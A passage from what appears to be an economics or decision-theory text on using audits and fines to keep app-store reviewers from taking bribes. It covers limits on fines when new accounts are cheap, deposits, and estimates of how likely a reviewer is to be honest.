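With one audit in five and a fine of 400, the store can deter bribes only up to 100. If the developer offers 10,000, the store would have to audit 96% of the apps, which would leave little need for the reviewer. For some sources, no fine would make truthful reporting the best choice. Garbo worked for a government at war, and German intelligence could not have imposed a penalty that made it best for him to tell the truth about Normandy.

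The limit is lower when people can open new accounts, because an owner will abandon an account rather than pay a fine larger than the loss from abandoning it. If a replacement account costs 5, the largest effective fine is 5, and deterring a gain of 100 requires an audit rate of 95%. The store could demand a deposit of 400 before accepting reports, but this would turn away honest reviewers who can't afford it.

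The store rarely knows what offers its reviewers receive, but it may have a rough idea of their size. Suppose it thinks that 70% of reviewers will never get an offer above 100, and 90% will never get one above 200. With a fine of 400, it can then expect a reviewer to be honest with probability 0.7, and a fine of 800 raises this to 0.9. Most Probable Realisation needs honesty probabilities like these, and camouflage can't inflate them because they don't rest on a track record. They aren't independent, though, because one rich developer can make large offers to several reviewers at once.

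If a reviewer's offers are certain to stay below the limit, the store can go back to the accuracy model and weight his reports by how often his evidence is right. This applies to most people who lie for money when lying is easy, but it applies to a malicious source only if that source loses more from the penalty than it would gain from the wrong decision.
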